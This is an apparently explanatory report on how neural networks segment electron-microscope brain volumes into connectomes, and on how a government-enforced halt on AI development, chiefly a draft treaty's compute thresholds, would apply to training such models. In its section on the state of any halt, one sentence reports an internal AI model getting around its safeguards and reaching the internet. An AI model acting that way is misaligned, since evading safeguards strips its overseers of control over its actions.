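# Licensing brain-mapping segmentation models during a halt on AI development

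## Mapping neurons from microscope images, and the question a halt raises

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. Neuroscientists draw these maps from electron-microscope images, which are sharp enough to show single synapses. The first connectome, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, covers about 300 neurons, and people traced it by hand. The largest finished so far, that of a male fruit fly, covers about 166,000. Neural networks did most of the tracing for that map, and people corrected the result. Those networks are AI models that have to be trained, so an enforced stop to AI development could also affect brain mapping, even if its drafters never considered the field.

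### From tissue to voxels

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. Laboratories fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each section in an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces the cells, and people correct the tracing.

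Surgeons removed one sample, known as H01, from the cortex of a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy in the tissue underneath. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues stained it with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut 5,019 sections averaging 33.9 nanometres thick, which make a stack 0.17 millimetres thick (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*).

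Larger samples increase the risk of losing several sections in a row during cutting, which leaves a gap that breaks the neurons crossing it. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the MICrONS project, which cut nearly 28,000 sections to map about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it at any sign of such a loss. Five automated microscopes then took about six months to image the sections and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of raw data.

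The smallest unit of a flat image is the pixel. Images aligned in a stack form a volume, whose smallest unit is the voxel, as wide as a pixel and as deep as one section. FlyWire, a map of a female fruit fly's whole brain, has voxels of 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, so its images are ten times coarser in depth than across (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). The male fly map was made with another technique, in which an ion beam shaves the face of a block of tissue and an electron microscope photographs each fresh surface. The map's voxels are cubes with 8-nanometre sides. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, ran seven of these instruments for 13 months and collected 160 trillion voxels, covering 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue.

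A single section shows neurons only in cross-section, as thousands of small patches packed edge to edge. The image doesn't show which patches belong to the same cell, so each patch has to be matched with its continuation on the next section, for as far as the neuron runs. The longest excitatory axon (a neuron's output fibre) that Bae and colleagues proofread is 18.9 millimetres long and makes 2,483 output synapses. A fibre that ran straight across sections 40 nanometres thick would pass through 25,000 of them in every millimetre. Segmentation does this matching by assigning every voxel to the neuron or other cell it belongs to. The wiring diagram depends on it, because a synapse counts as a connection between two neurons only when the tracing leads back to a known cell on both sides.

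### Split errors, merge errors and proofreading

Segmentation goes wrong in two ways. A split error cuts one neuron into pieces, so the synapses on a stray piece belong to no known cell. A merge error joins two neurons into one, which gives the combined object a set of connections that neither cell has alone. Damage to the sections causes many errors of both kinds. In the mouse volume, large folds shifted neighbouring sections against each other, and Bae and colleagues identify these shifts as the main cause of reconstruction errors.

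Reducing merge errors tends to increase split errors, and vice versa. The software produces fragments and then joins some of them, and its makers can set how readily it does so. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published their human sample at two such settings and had people correct 104 cells under each. With the readier setting, a cell needed on average 400 corrections of merge errors and 238 of split errors. With the stricter one, it needed 257 and 504. They based their analyses on the stricter setting, although it required more corrections per cell in total (761 against 638, by addition). The MICrONS mouse data suggest why a laboratory might make that choice. After automatic segmentation, they contained 7,050 objects in which a total of 17,753 neurons had fused, and nobody could analyse those cells until the team had separated them.

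Finding and correcting these errors is called proofreading. A proofreader opens the reconstruction in a three-dimensional viewer, joins pieces that belong together and separates pieces that do not. The two fly maps took an estimated 33 and 44 person-years of proofreading. Additional software now does some of this work, and an automated workflow made more than 164,000 of the edits to the mouse volume.

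Even a finished map leaves many synapses only partly attached to neurons. Berg and colleagues report that 94 percent of the sending sides of synapses in the male fly's neuropil (the tissue where neurons connect) belong to a proofread neuron, but only 42 percent of the receiving sides do. Both sides belong to proofread neurons in 40.1 percent of connections. Most of what is missing sits on thin twigs that the segmentation failed to attach to their neurons. For the female brain, Dorkenwald and colleagues argue that this loss spares nearly all connections of more than nine synapses, which are the ones most users of the map need. A "complete" map therefore includes essentially every neuron that can be traced, but not every synapse.

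### Four reconstructions

The reference cases below are FlyWire, H01, MICrONS and the male fly map. The male fly map first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, and *Cell* published it in September 2026. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google Research call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

| Reconstruction | Tissue | Published | Size | Synapses | Segmenter | Source |
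|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H01 | Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | May 2024 | about 57,000 cells | about 150 million | Flood-filling network | Shapson-Coe and colleagues |
| FlyWire | Whole brain of a female fruit fly | October 2024 | 139,255 neurons | 54.5 million | Affinity network | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| MICrONS | Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | April 2025 | more than 200,000 cells | 524 million | Affinity network | Bae and colleagues |
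| Male fly | Whole brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | September 2026 | 166,691 neurons | 125 million | Flood-filling network | Berg and colleagues; Januszewski and Jain |

The mammalian and fly figures are not directly comparable. The mammalian figures count all cells and every synapse the software detected. In the human sample, supporting cells called glia outnumber neurons two to one. The fly figures are stricter. FlyWire's 54.5 million counts only the synapses between its reconstructed neurons, out of about 130 million in the whole brain. The 125 million for the male fly matches the 40.1 percent of 312 million detected connections that have a proofread neuron on both sides.

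The maps also differ in how finished they are. Both fly teams proofread neurons throughout the nervous system they had imaged. In the mouse volume, the team has separated 84,035 neurons from one another, and 1,433 of those have proofread axons. Shapson-Coe and colleagues consider it infeasible for a single laboratory to proofread the whole human sample. Both mammalian volumes also cover only part of a brain. According to Januszewski and Jain, the next maps will be a fully proofread zebrafish brain and a portion of the mouse brain. Images of a whole mouse brain would total about an exabyte, some 700 times the 1.4 petabytes of H01.

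Two of the four teams used an affinity network, which predicts whether neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell, followed by a separate step that groups the voxels into objects. The other two used a flood-filling network, which starts from one point and grows a single neuron outward. Dorkenwald and colleagues, who used an affinity network, describe its boundary-detecting approach as older than flood filling and less computationally demanding. They report a finished map about as accurate as an earlier flood-filled map of half a fly brain. A rule that permitted only one of the two designs would have excluded half of these reconstructions.

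### Training, inference and FLOP

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the process of setting them. To train a segmenter, developers take small blocks of tissue in which people have already coloured in each neuron by hand, run the network on them, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference between its output and the colouring. They repeat this many times. Inference means running the finished network, with its parameters fixed, on tissue that nobody has coloured in.

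A halt could stop training and still permit inference. Laboratories could then keep segmenting new tissue, but only with networks trained before the halt. Segmentation networks are still improving. Januszewski and Jain report that adding synthetic neurons to the training data made PATHFINDER, Google's current reconstruction system, faster and more accurate.

People measure the size of either job in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. All four teams used convolutional networks, whose successive layers compute new values for each voxel from the values of the voxels around it. Suppose one layer computes 32 new values per voxel from 32 old values at each of the 27 voxels in a 3 × 3 × 3 block. It needs 27 × 32 × 32 = 27,648 multiplications per voxel and about as many additions, or roughly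 55,000 FLOP. One pass of that layer over the 160 trillion voxels of the male fly volume takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or nine billion billion. That is for one hypothetical layer, and a real network has many. Training takes more FLOP per voxel than inference, since each step also runs the calculation backwards to find how to adjust the network, but it works on far less tissue.

### Emulation and the state of any halt

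Some people want brain maps for whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues write that this requires recordings of neural activity, maps of brain structure, and the means to run the model. One motive they mention is the hope of building AI systems with the same architecture as the human brain, which might be easier to align with human values. They do not argue for a halt, but one possible use of a halt is to develop emulation as a route to advanced AI that does not depend on scaling up today's general models. Anyone who wants to use a halt this way needs connectomes while it lasts, and nobody can trace a mammalian brain by hand, so the halt would have to allow segmentation models. It is less certain how much this would help, because a licence to train them would remove only one of several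 obstacles to emulation. Electron microscopy shows little of the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves, and Zanichelli and colleagues count inferring function from structure among the unsolved problems.

A halt here means a government-enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, not a company's own decision to wait. None was in force at the beginning of December 2026. In September, after world leaders at the United Nations had called for restraint, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and asked for practical solutions. That same week, the campaigner Andrea Miotti was still urging governments to ban superintelligence, in Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The pauses that did happen were voluntary. According to Business Standard's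 *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off the first and largest stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he also asked for the US government to be given the power to halt advanced development temporarily, which implies that it did not already have that power. He endorsed bills then under negotiation in Congress, but these concerned exports of chips and similar technology. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dated 3 December, adds that Anthropic's smaller-scale research was continuing and that Amodei expected that only a law would secure general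 compliance.

None of these measures binds a laboratory that segments brain tissue, but an enforced halt might. Google, for example, trains general models and also employs the researchers who develop flood-filling networks and helped build both H01 and the male fly map. A halt on everything a company trains would stop both lines of work, while a halt on general models alone would need some way to distinguish them from segmentation models.

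Before starting, a laboratory that had just imaged a volume of brain tissue would then need to know whether it may train a segmentation model, which limits on size, data and methods it must accept in return for permission, and how much those limits would delay the finished map.

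## What has to be trained to reconstruct a brain volume

A laboratory applying for a licence would first have to list the models it plans to train. No single network turns microscope images into a wiring diagram. The images pass through a chain of programs, only some of which have trained parameters, and teams choose different programs for the same step. The usual steps, in order, are:

| Step | Input | Output | What new tissue requires |
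|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning images | Images of neighbouring sections | The shift that brings each part of an image into line with the next section | Nothing with older software; a network can train on the new images without hand labelling |
| Repairing gaps | Images on both sides of a missing layer | Artificial images for that layer | Training on intact parts of the new volume |
| Segmenting neurons | Aligned images | A label for each voxel, giving the fragment it belongs to | Often further training on a small block that people have coloured in |
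| Joining fragments | Fragments, with the segmenter's predictions or the fragments' shapes | Larger objects, ideally whole neurons | A newly tuned threshold, or proofread neurons if the method uses a trained shape model |
| Detecting synapses | Aligned images and the segmentation | The position of each synapse and the two neurons it connects | Often further training on synapses that people have marked |

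Many teams also train models to help with proofreading, such as the one that Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Autoproof*.

### Aligning images and repairing gaps

Alignment software works out how far to shift each part of an image so that its cells line up with those in the next section. Older software matches visible features and needs no training. Newer pipelines use convolutional networks, which developers can train without hand-labelled examples because a good shift makes neighbouring sections look alike, and a program can measure that likeness. A laboratory can therefore train an aligner on its own raw images, and has good reason to, since poor alignment often limits the accuracy of segmentation.

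Ion-beam microscopy, the technique behind the male fly map, is slow, so laboratories cut a large specimen into slabs and image several at once. Each cut destroys a thin layer of tissue and distorts the faces on either side, so the neurons no longer quite meet when software puts the slabs back together. A generative model, meaning a network that produces new images instead of labelling existing ones, can use the images on both sides of the gap to produce images for the missing layer. Developers can train it on intact tissue from the same volume by hiding a layer and scoring how well the model restores it.

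The restored layer is a guess. If the model links an axon to the wrong neighbour, the segmenter will follow the false link, and a proofreader who checks the images there will see artificial ones that show the same link. A careful laboratory would mark the artificial voxels so that proofreaders know which neurons cross a seam.

Teams that cut thin sections have similar trouble with folds and lost sections. Before one flood-filling network segmented about forty trillion voxels of a female fly's brain, its developers realigned sections locally and replaced damaged areas with synthetic content. The segmentation was largely free of merge errors. Another kind of generative model restyles images of new tissue to resemble those a segmenter was trained on. This saves hand labelling, but the laboratory has to train the restyling model.

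A laboratory can also leave the images alone and train the segmenter to cope with damage. In *Superhuman Accuracy on the SNEMI3D Connectomics Challenge*, Lee, Zung and colleagues (2017) deliberately damaged their training images by shifting sections sideways by up to 17 pixels, blanking out up to five sections in a block, and blurring others. Networks trained this way coped much better with simulated misalignment than networks trained on clean images. The exception was one network that did worse than the others once the shifts grew large, and Lee and colleagues had not investigated why.

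### Flood-filling networks

Most earlier segmenters worked in two stages. A network marked the boundaries between cells, and a separate algorithm grouped the voxels inside them. Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016), in *Flood-Filling Networks*, objected that developers tuned the boundary network without regard to how the grouping algorithm would use its output. They replaced both stages with one network that traces a single neuron at a time. The network is recurrent, which means that its output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. A run goes as follows:

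1. A program picks a starting voxel. It runs an edge filter over the images and chooses a point as far as possible from any suspected boundary.
2. The network receives a block of image measuring 33 × 33 × 17 voxels around that point, together with a mask of the same size. The mask gives, for each voxel, the current probability that it belongs to the neuron. At the start the central voxel has a value of 0.95 and all the others have 0.05.
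3. The network returns an updated mask, and the program writes it onto a canvas that covers the whole volume.
4. The program checks the mask on the six faces of a smaller box around the centre, 8 voxels away within the section and 4 voxels away in depth. Wherever the highest value on a face reaches 0.9, it adds that voxel to a queue of places to visit.
5. The program moves the network's field of view to the next place in the queue, supplies the image there along with whatever the canvas already holds, and repeats the process. It never visits the same place twice.
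6. When the queue is empty, the object has stopped growing. All voxels at or above 0.9 become one segment, and the program moves to the next starting voxel.

The voxels in this test measured 10 by 10 by 20 nanometres, so the block was about a third of a micrometre on each side. Each move covered 80 nanometres, so following one millimetre of straight axon would take at least 12,500 moves. The blocks overlap, and the network must reprocess each piece of image for every neuron that passes through it. In the 2016 test, the network needed about 33 times as many FLOP as an affinity network.

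Januszewski and colleagues designed their method to favour split errors over merge errors. Once the network rates a voxel below 0.5, meaning the voxel probably lies outside the neuron, later visits can lower that rating but not raise it. A reconstructed neuron may therefore stop growing too early, but it is less likely to spread into its neighbour late in the run.

The network is a plain stack of convolutions. Each layer carries information one voxel further, so it takes about 17 layers for the edge of the block to influence the centre. Januszewski and colleagues found that fewer layers reduced accuracy and more did not improve it. They give no parameter count, but the design allows a rough estimate. If each layer computed 32 values per voxel from the previous layer's 32, it would have about 27,600 weights, and 17 such layers would have about 470,000. Using 64 values per voxel instead would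 raise the total to about 1.9 million.

For training, people labelled 33 small blocks of zebra finch brain by hand, totalling 131 million voxels. This was less than 0.03 percent of the full set of images, which had about 500 billion. The developers drew training examples at random from these blocks, then repeated the ones in which the neuron filled only a small part of the view. This was meant to make the network sensitive to thin structures, such as axons and the narrow necks of dendritic spines (small bumps on a neuron's input branches).

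To test the result, people traced the centre lines of 221 neuron fragments in a separate block, about a millimetre of path in total, and divided the lines into 5,234 short edges. An edge counted as correct if both its ends lay in the same segment and no other neuron shared that segment. The flood-filling network got 98.5 percent of edges right and merged none. The best of the older pipelines, an affinity network followed by a trained joining step, got 96.3 percent right and merged 1.7 percent. These scores are probably too high for all the methods, because the team used the same block to choose each method's settings and the best saved version of the flood-filling network. Accuracy also varied considerably between saved versions.

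Edge accuracy is a poor measure of how far someone can follow a neuron before reaching an error, so researchers use expected run length, the average length of error-free path around a randomly chosen point on a neuron. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) recommends this measure because biologists can compare it with the real length of neurons. It also tracks the merge rate separately, since people can correct the remaining errors efficiently only if merges are very rare. *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks* (2018) reports an average error-free path of 1.1 millimetres in zebra finch brain. The longest proofread axon in the mouse volume is about 17 times that length.

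Merge errors have since become uncommon in this tissue. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome* (2025), an expert reviewed 500 randomly selected neurons of the region's main type and found six merged with another cell or a stray piece of axon. Split errors remained, including breaks in the axons of every projecting class.

### Affinity networks and agglomeration

The affinity networks behind FlyWire and MICrONS make a much smaller prediction. For each voxel, they estimate how likely the next voxel along each axis is to belong to the same cell. They compute these estimates, called affinities, for the whole image at once, without tracing any particular neuron.

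Lee and colleagues used a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages, so that each value summarises a wider area, and then enlarges it again while adding back fine detail saved from the earlier stages. Their images were about five times coarser in depth than across, so they never shrank them in depth and used flat, two-dimensional filters at the finest scale. The network had 1.5 million parameters. Of the two previous leaders on the same benchmark, one had 35 million parameters and the other combined three networks of 18 million each.

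They trained it on a single hand-labelled stack of 1,024 × 1,024 × 100 voxels, about 105 million, and set aside the last 20 sections to check progress. They also trained it to predict links between more distant voxels, up to 27 apart within a section and four apart in depth. This was meant to make the network take more context into account, and it improved the short-range predictions, which were the only ones they used to build neurons.

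Two algorithms without trained parameters then turn the affinities into neurons. The first, watershed, groups voxels with strong links and lets each group spread until it meets another. Developers set it to produce more fragments, called supervoxels, than there are cells, so that few of them contain parts of two cells.

The second algorithm, agglomeration, joins the supervoxels. It averages the affinities along the whole contact between each touching pair, joins the pair with the highest average, recalculates, and repeats until the best remaining average falls below a threshold. Averaging protects against small faults in the image. For example, fragments A and B might touch at 400 places with an average affinity of 0.85. Fragments A and C also touch at 400 places, but 10 of those have an affinity of 0.95 because of a smudge, and the rest have 0.05. The average for A and C is 0.07, so the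 software joins A to B but not to C, whereas a rule that joined fragments on any single strong affinity would have fused all three.

In 2017 this system became the first to beat the human score on SNEMI3D, a public benchmark for tracing neurons. The benchmark uses the Rand error, which is zero for a perfect segmentation and rises as more pairs of voxels are wrongly joined or separated. Lee and colleagues scored 0.033 with agglomeration, and 0.026 without it by averaging the network's predictions over 16 rotated and flipped copies of the images. The human score was 0.060.

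They cautioned that an expert with a three-dimensional viewer could still readily find mistakes in their entry, and that the human score itself depends on who does the tracing and with what tools. They concluded that the benchmark had become obsolete, but did not claim that anyone had solved the problem. The test stack was also tiny. Multiplying its dimensions gives about 110 cubic micrometres, roughly a ten-millionth of a cubic millimetre.

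To compare versions of their own system, they used another measure, the variation of information:

VI(S, T) = H(S|T) + H(T|S)

Here S is the software's segmentation and T is the correct one. H(S|T) is the uncertainty about a voxel's segment when its true neuron is known, and it grows with split errors. H(T|S) is the uncertainty about the true neuron when the segment is known, and it grows with merge errors. Before agglomeration, a network trained without simulated damage or long-range links scored 0.935, and a network trained with both scored 0.529, where lower is better. Agglomeration, which joins segments and needs no training, changed the scores to 0.568 and 0.513, removing most of the difference between the basic training run and the elaborate one. If that held for larger volumes, a laboratory with strict limits on training could recover some accuracy in the steps that need no training.

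The MICrONS team scaled up this approach to a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. After aligning the images, it ran a network that detected the boundaries between cells, then joined the resulting fragments by mean affinity agglomeration. It limited which fragments the software could join, based on their size and type. A constraint on type requires telling, for example, an axon from a dendrite, so a team that uses one may have another trained model to declare. The software divided the work among many cloud computers and stored the results of each stage so the team could check them for faults.

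The mouse volume also shows how misleading a benchmark score can be. Eight years after the software beat the human score on SNEMI3D, Bae and colleagues published a segmentation with 1,046,656 proofreading edits, all in one part of the volume. They built ChunkedGraph so that many people and programs could edit a reconstruction of that size at the same time. The automated workflow made more than 164,000 of the edits, about 16 percent. The proofreaders also concentrated on the neurons that particular studies needed, so some cells are much more complete than others.

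### Joining fragments by shape: PATHFINDER

Flood-filling and affinity networks both work from a small window of the image. Some mistakes are hard to detect at that scale but obvious in the shape of the whole object. Neurons branch like trees, so an object that contains a loop, or two long axons crossing in an X, probably contains a merge error.

Google's PATHFINDER system uses shape to decide which fragments belong together. It segments the images, identifies possible ways to assemble the fragments, and then evaluates whether each resulting shape is plausible (Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, 2025 preprint). *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail SHAPE, the trained classifier that judges the shapes.

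The program starts with a flood-filled segmentation that deliberately leaves neurons in many pieces. It joins the pieces step by step, using a classifier to choose which joins to accept. Software covers the surface of a candidate object with a mesh and samples points from it, and the classifier uses these points rather than the microscope images. In the work by Rieger and colleagues, each example consists of 8,192 points within 10 micrometres of a spot on the neuron's centre line, with information such as the direction the surface faces at each point. The classifier returns a score, and the system treats anything below a set threshold as implausible. Moving the threshold trades split errors against merge errors. The system then searches through combinations of joins for the best overall reconstruction.

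Training the classifier requires examples of both good and bad shapes. Good ones come from neurons that people have already proofread, so part of a reconstruction has to be finished first. Developers can easily make bad ones by joining pieces of two different neurons. According to Rieger and colleagues, the shortage of proofread examples limits the classifier's accuracy. They addressed it by generating synthetic neuron shapes, and Google trained separate generators for mouse, zebra finch and fruit fly because neurons differ in shape between species. A laboratory working on a new species would therefore probably have to train a new classifier, and would need some proofread neurons of that species to do so.

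The PATHFINDER team tested the system on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, which it had imaged using ion-beam milling and a multi-beam scanning electron microscope. People had proofread the entire volume, so the team could count every remaining error. The team reports that PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. When Rieger and colleagues repeated the original training, they found 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon. Adding synthetic shapes reduced this to 0.76. Both figures use the threshold that gave the fewest total errors.

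Rieger and colleagues note that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of neural wiring. At 0.79 errors per millimetre, or about one every 1.3 millimetres, people would have to find and correct about three million errors in four kilometres of wiring. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than a cubic millimetre.

It is unclear whether the test used only axons held out from training. Rieger and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,795 axons and kept 263 for validation, but they then describe counting errors across all reconstructed axons in the volume, which would include the training set. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, say instead that the improvement from synthetic shapes was measured on held-out axons. In either case, the training and test axons came from the same block of tissue, so the result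 does not show how well the system would work on another species, or on thin sections with folds and gaps.

The best-known claim about PATHFINDER is that it makes proofreading up to 84 times faster. The PATHFINDER team got this figure by comparing its system with earlier estimates of the work needed for a whole mouse brain, not by timing proofreaders on two versions of the same brain. Rieger and colleagues, who follow the same method, start from 300,000 person-years, the lower estimate in a 2023 report by Jefferis and colleagues for the research funder Wellcome. Dividing by 84 leaves about 3,600 person-years. Both numbers are projections, and the second assumes that the error rate from one piece of cortex would hold throughout the brain. Even 3,600 person-years would be roughly 80 to 110 times the effort that went into proofreading either of the fly maps.

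The claim supports licensing a shape classifier, but a licensing officer should not assume that a given project will finish 84 times faster. A smaller volume in a new species may have few proofread neurons to train on, and its errors may have other causes.

### Detecting synapses

Segmentation does not show where neurons connect, so another model has to find the synapses. In many pipelines, one network marks the cleft, the narrow gap between the two cells, and a second model identifies the cell on each side.

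Synful, a method that Buhmann and colleagues published in 2021 for a whole fly brain, does both with one network. It marks the voxels on the receiving side of each synapse and predicts an arrow from each voxel to the sending side. A program then groups the marked voxels, discards groups with low scores, and follows the arrows to find the partner. Finally, it attaches both ends to the neurons in the segmentation.

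People can label training data for Synful, a synapse detector, by marking points instead of colouring in whole cells, and can do so before the neurons are segmented. A laboratory could therefore train its synapse detector and its segmenter at the same time. It would have to declare two models, but each would need only a modest amount of hand labelling.

Some teams train extra models that add detail to a finished map. One kind uses a synapse's appearance to infer which chemical the neuron releases, and so whether the connection probably excites or inhibits its target. To train it, a laboratory needs synapses whose chemical it already knows. Other models outline mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, or trace microtubules, thin fibres inside the neuron that help proofreaders follow its path. A wiring diagram doesn't strictly need any of these, although emulation would benefit from knowing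 which connections excite and which inhibit.

### Reusing pretrained models

A laboratory doesn't have to train all of this from scratch. *Catena* (Mohinta, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2026) provides a free software suite that includes trained weights (the values of a network's parameters) and the data used to train them. A laboratory can run the models on its own images or fine-tune them (continue training them on a small amount of new labelled data).

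Catena's segmenter combines affinities with local shape descriptors, a method that Sheridan and colleagues published in 2023. Besides predicting links between voxels, the network estimates the size, elongation and direction of the piece of neuron around each voxel. This extra task serves much the same purpose as Lee and colleagues' long-range links. According to Mohinta and colleagues, the method matches flood-filling networks in accuracy and runs about 100 times faster. Watershed and agglomeration then group the voxels. Neither has trained parameters, but a laboratory still has to check results against labelled tissue to choose the threshold at which agglomeration stops.

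The suite includes a rewritten version of Synful for synapses and modules for the optional labels, and it connects to existing proofreading tools. Each module comes packaged with the other software it needs, so it should behave the same way on different computers. For very large volumes, Catena cuts the images into chunks, spreads them over many processors and records which ones are finished, so the laboratory can resume after a crash without repeating completed work.

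The suite has no module for aligning images or repairing gaps, and nothing comparable to PATHFINDER's shape classifier. Mohinta and colleagues list the accuracy measures that each module can calculate, but do not publish scores for the pretrained models. Catena therefore shows that a laboratory can start from existing weights, but not how accurate those weights will be on tissue from a different animal or microscope.

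Other evidence suggests that the amount of training needed varies. WEBKNOSSOS, which sells a reconstruction service, says on its sales page, *End-to-end solution for connectomic reconstruction*, that its models worked immediately on new mouse tissue but had to be retrained for macaque and human tissue. *Automated Neurite Segmentation in the Marmoset Prefrontal Cortex Using Large-Volume Serial TEM* (2026) describes a workflow for small laboratories in which the team trained an affinity network with a public toolkit and corrected the output by hand. *Probe-EM* (2026) checks neuron tracings with an existing model that needs no further training.

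Laboratories can also pay a company to do the whole reconstruction. WEBKNOSSOS offers alignment, segmentation, synapse detection and the finished connectome for a volume of up to five terabytes, at 30,000 to 80,000 euros before tax. It quotes two to six months for the work. The company would then do any training, so it, rather than the laboratory, would probably need the licence.

If a halt banned training but not inference, a laboratory with a new mouse volume might still get a usable first segmentation from public weights. A laboratory with macaque tissue might not, because it would first have to fine-tune the models, which is a form of training.

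## What the rules of a halt would allow

Whether a laboratory could fine-tune a model for macaque tissue during a halt would depend on the wording of the halt. Several groups have published draft rules for one. The most detailed draft is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a complete treaty text with commentary on each article.

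Under the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that prevents anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, at first just those two countries, would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, would write and apply the technical rules, and either country could veto its decisions. When Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

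### Whether a segmenter counts as AI

Article II defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or action in physical, social or cyber domains, including systems that learn from experience and improve. A segmentation network fits this definition because it learns from labelled images of tissue and then traces neurons in new images.

Scher and colleagues adapted this definition from a whistleblower bill by the US senator Chuck Grassley, and they concede that it is "possibly too broad". They would like to exclude obviously safe systems, such as spellcheck and image recognition. Segmentation is a form of image recognition, so they probably didn't mean to include it. But they suggest the exclusion only in the commentary, and the treaty text doesn't contain it. They kept the definition wide because a ban on machine learning alone might push developers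 towards techniques it didn't cover.

Counting as AI has few consequences by itself, because the main duties in the draft apply to training runs. The draft defines a training run as any process, including fine-tuning, that optimises an AI's parameters with gradient-based or other search or learning methods. A laboratory that trained an aligner, a segmenter, a shape classifier and a synapse detector would conduct four training runs. Each model seems to count separately, because the definition refers to the parameters of "an AI" and Article II has no rule for adding up the computation of several models that work in a chain.

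A laboratory could go on using its existing networks, because running a finished model is not a training run. But it would have to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility, whatever it ran there.

### The computation thresholds

Article IV sorts training runs by the number of FLOP they use. It sets two main limits, the Monitored Threshold at 10^22 and the Strict Threshold at 10^24, and a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models.

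| Computation in the run | Training a new model | Further training of a model made before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Report and approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned without a carve-out | Banned |

The draft would also require a laboratory to count its operations both as performed and as converted to their 16-bit equivalent, then report the higher total. Training in 8-bit numbers would therefore not lower the reported total. Operations in 32-bit numbers would presumably count double, since the draft's measure of chip capacity depends on bit length.

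None of these limits depends on what a model does. In a post explaining its choice, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that it would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Computation can be estimated before training. But nobody knows how much of it would produce a superintelligence. Known scaling laws predict how a model's error falls as computation grows, but they assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. The institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

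It therefore set the Strict Threshold slightly below the computation used for models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. Existing laws set much higher thresholds. As one reader commented under the post, the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify high-risk general models, and a California law uses 10^26.

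The Monitored Threshold is set at 10^22 FLOP for practical reasons. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. A segmenter with a few million parameters should stay well below it. Article IV lets a laboratory conduct a run below the threshold "without oversight or approval", so under this draft most brain-mapping laboratories would need no licence to train their segmenters.

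That freedom could shrink, because the Director-General could lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. After thirty days, the change would need the Executive Council's approval. Any pressure on the thresholds would probably be downward, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the coalition cut the Monitored Threshold at the same rate, it would reach about 4 × 10^19 FLOP after five years, low enough to include some scientific models. The research restrictions are meant to stop that trend, so the cuts might never be necessary. Another commenter thought it possible to build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, and argued that governments could not enforce a limit that low and should plan on not having to.

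### Fine-tuning an old segmenter

Any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training, and Article IV bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues wrote this limit with large general models in mind. By their count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have openly released weights, so an authority could not stop people from running them, but it could stop anyone from improving them substantially.

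The limit also covers Catena's pretrained segmenter and a flood-filling network from 2018, because the definition of post-training does not depend on the original model's size or purpose. A laboratory that fine-tuned one of these could use up to 10^22 FLOP without approval and up to 10^23 with it, while a laboratory that trained a new segmenter from scratch on the same tissue could use up to 10^24 with approval. The stricter rule applies to the cheaper method, which small laboratories are most likely to use. This would affect only segmenters far larger than today's, but drafters could avoid it by applying the lower limit only when the original model took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

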